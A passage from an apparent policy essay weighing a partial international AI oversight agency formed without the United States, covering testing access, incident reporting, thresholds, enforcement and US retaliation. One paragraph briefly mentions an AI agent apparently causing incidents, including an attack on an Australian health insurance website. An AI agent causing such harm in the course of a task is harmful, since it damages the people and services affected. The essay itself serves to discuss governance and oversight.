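Such an agency could also agree on standards quickly. The voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act would be a practical starting point, since Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have already signed it. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed when the Commission's powers took effect. Members outside the EU could ask companies to meet the same standard before selling to their governments.

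Testing could leave some members with less information than others. AISI and its partners could test any open-weight model, including Chinese ones, on the day of its release. The Commission could demand access to a closed model on the EU market, but might not be allowed to pass the results to Kenya or Kazakhstan. Before a closed model's release, all members would depend on the developer for access. Members could also let inspectors into data centres on their territory, which could be significant because OpenAI has planned large sites in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. But those sites need American chips, and the United States controls the export of those chips.

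Incident reporting would probably bring the quickest benefit. Australia knows about the attack on its health insurance website, and the Commission receives reports under the AI Act. If they shared this information, they might notice that the same kind of agent had caused incidents in both places. The reports are confidential, so members would need rules on removing trade secrets and details that could help an attacker.

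The body could promise to meet whenever a model crossed a threshold. It could meet without anyone's permission, but it would need test results to know when a model had crossed the threshold. For a closed American model, it might have to wait until the developer published its own figures. Members could then warn hospitals and power companies, restrict the model at home and ask Washington to act, but they could not order a developer in California to pause.

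Enforcement would rest mainly on the EU. Other members would need new laws before they could block a model, and Britain has not passed such a law. Even a joint ban would not stop a developer from using the model internally to build its successor. AISI described this danger to Andy Burnham in November.

### Would a partial agency help or do harm?

Supporters can argue that a small agency would be ready when the United States and China changed their minds. G20 leaders could create the Financial Stability Board within months in 2009 because they expanded the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller group that richer countries had founded ten years earlier. An AI agency with working tests, secure laboratories and experienced staff could grow in the same way after a serious accident. Its members would also depend less on what the US government chose to tell them.

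However, the countries in the 1999 forum already supervised the world's most important banks, including the American ones. An AI agency without the United States would have much less experience with the most important AI companies and would have to learn mostly from open-weight models.

Others fear that an agency would provoke the American government. It could keep new models from AISI, threaten tariffs or impose sanctions on the agency's staff, as it did to staff of the International Criminal Court. It might also see European inspectors as rivals trying to slow American companies down. The risk of retaliation is the best argument for Burnham's caution. Smaller countries would feel such pressure more than the EU.

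Caution has not given Britain secure access to models either. The White House asked companies to withhold their models from AISI in the same month that Britain stayed out of the Call. Founders could reduce the risk of retaliation by inviting the United States and China from the start, applying the same tests to both countries' models and leaving fines to national authorities. These steps would make retaliation harder to justify to American companies that want common standards, though they would not satisfy an American government that rejects global governance on principle.

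A partial agency could also distract from the most important agreement, between the United States and China. Diplomats could spend years on budgets and voting rules while the public assumed that somebody was checking frontier AI. To avoid giving false reassurance, the agency would have to publish a list of the models it had been unable to test.

But scientists can develop verification methods before governments reach a political agreement. In 1976 Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, led a proposal for an international group of scientists to work out how to detect underground nuclear tests. The group spent two decades comparing methods and exchanging earthquake data before countries signed a treaty banning such tests in 1996. American and Soviet experts took part, so to follow this example, AI institutes would have to persuade American and Chinese scientists to join them. The treaty is still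 not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but its monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests.
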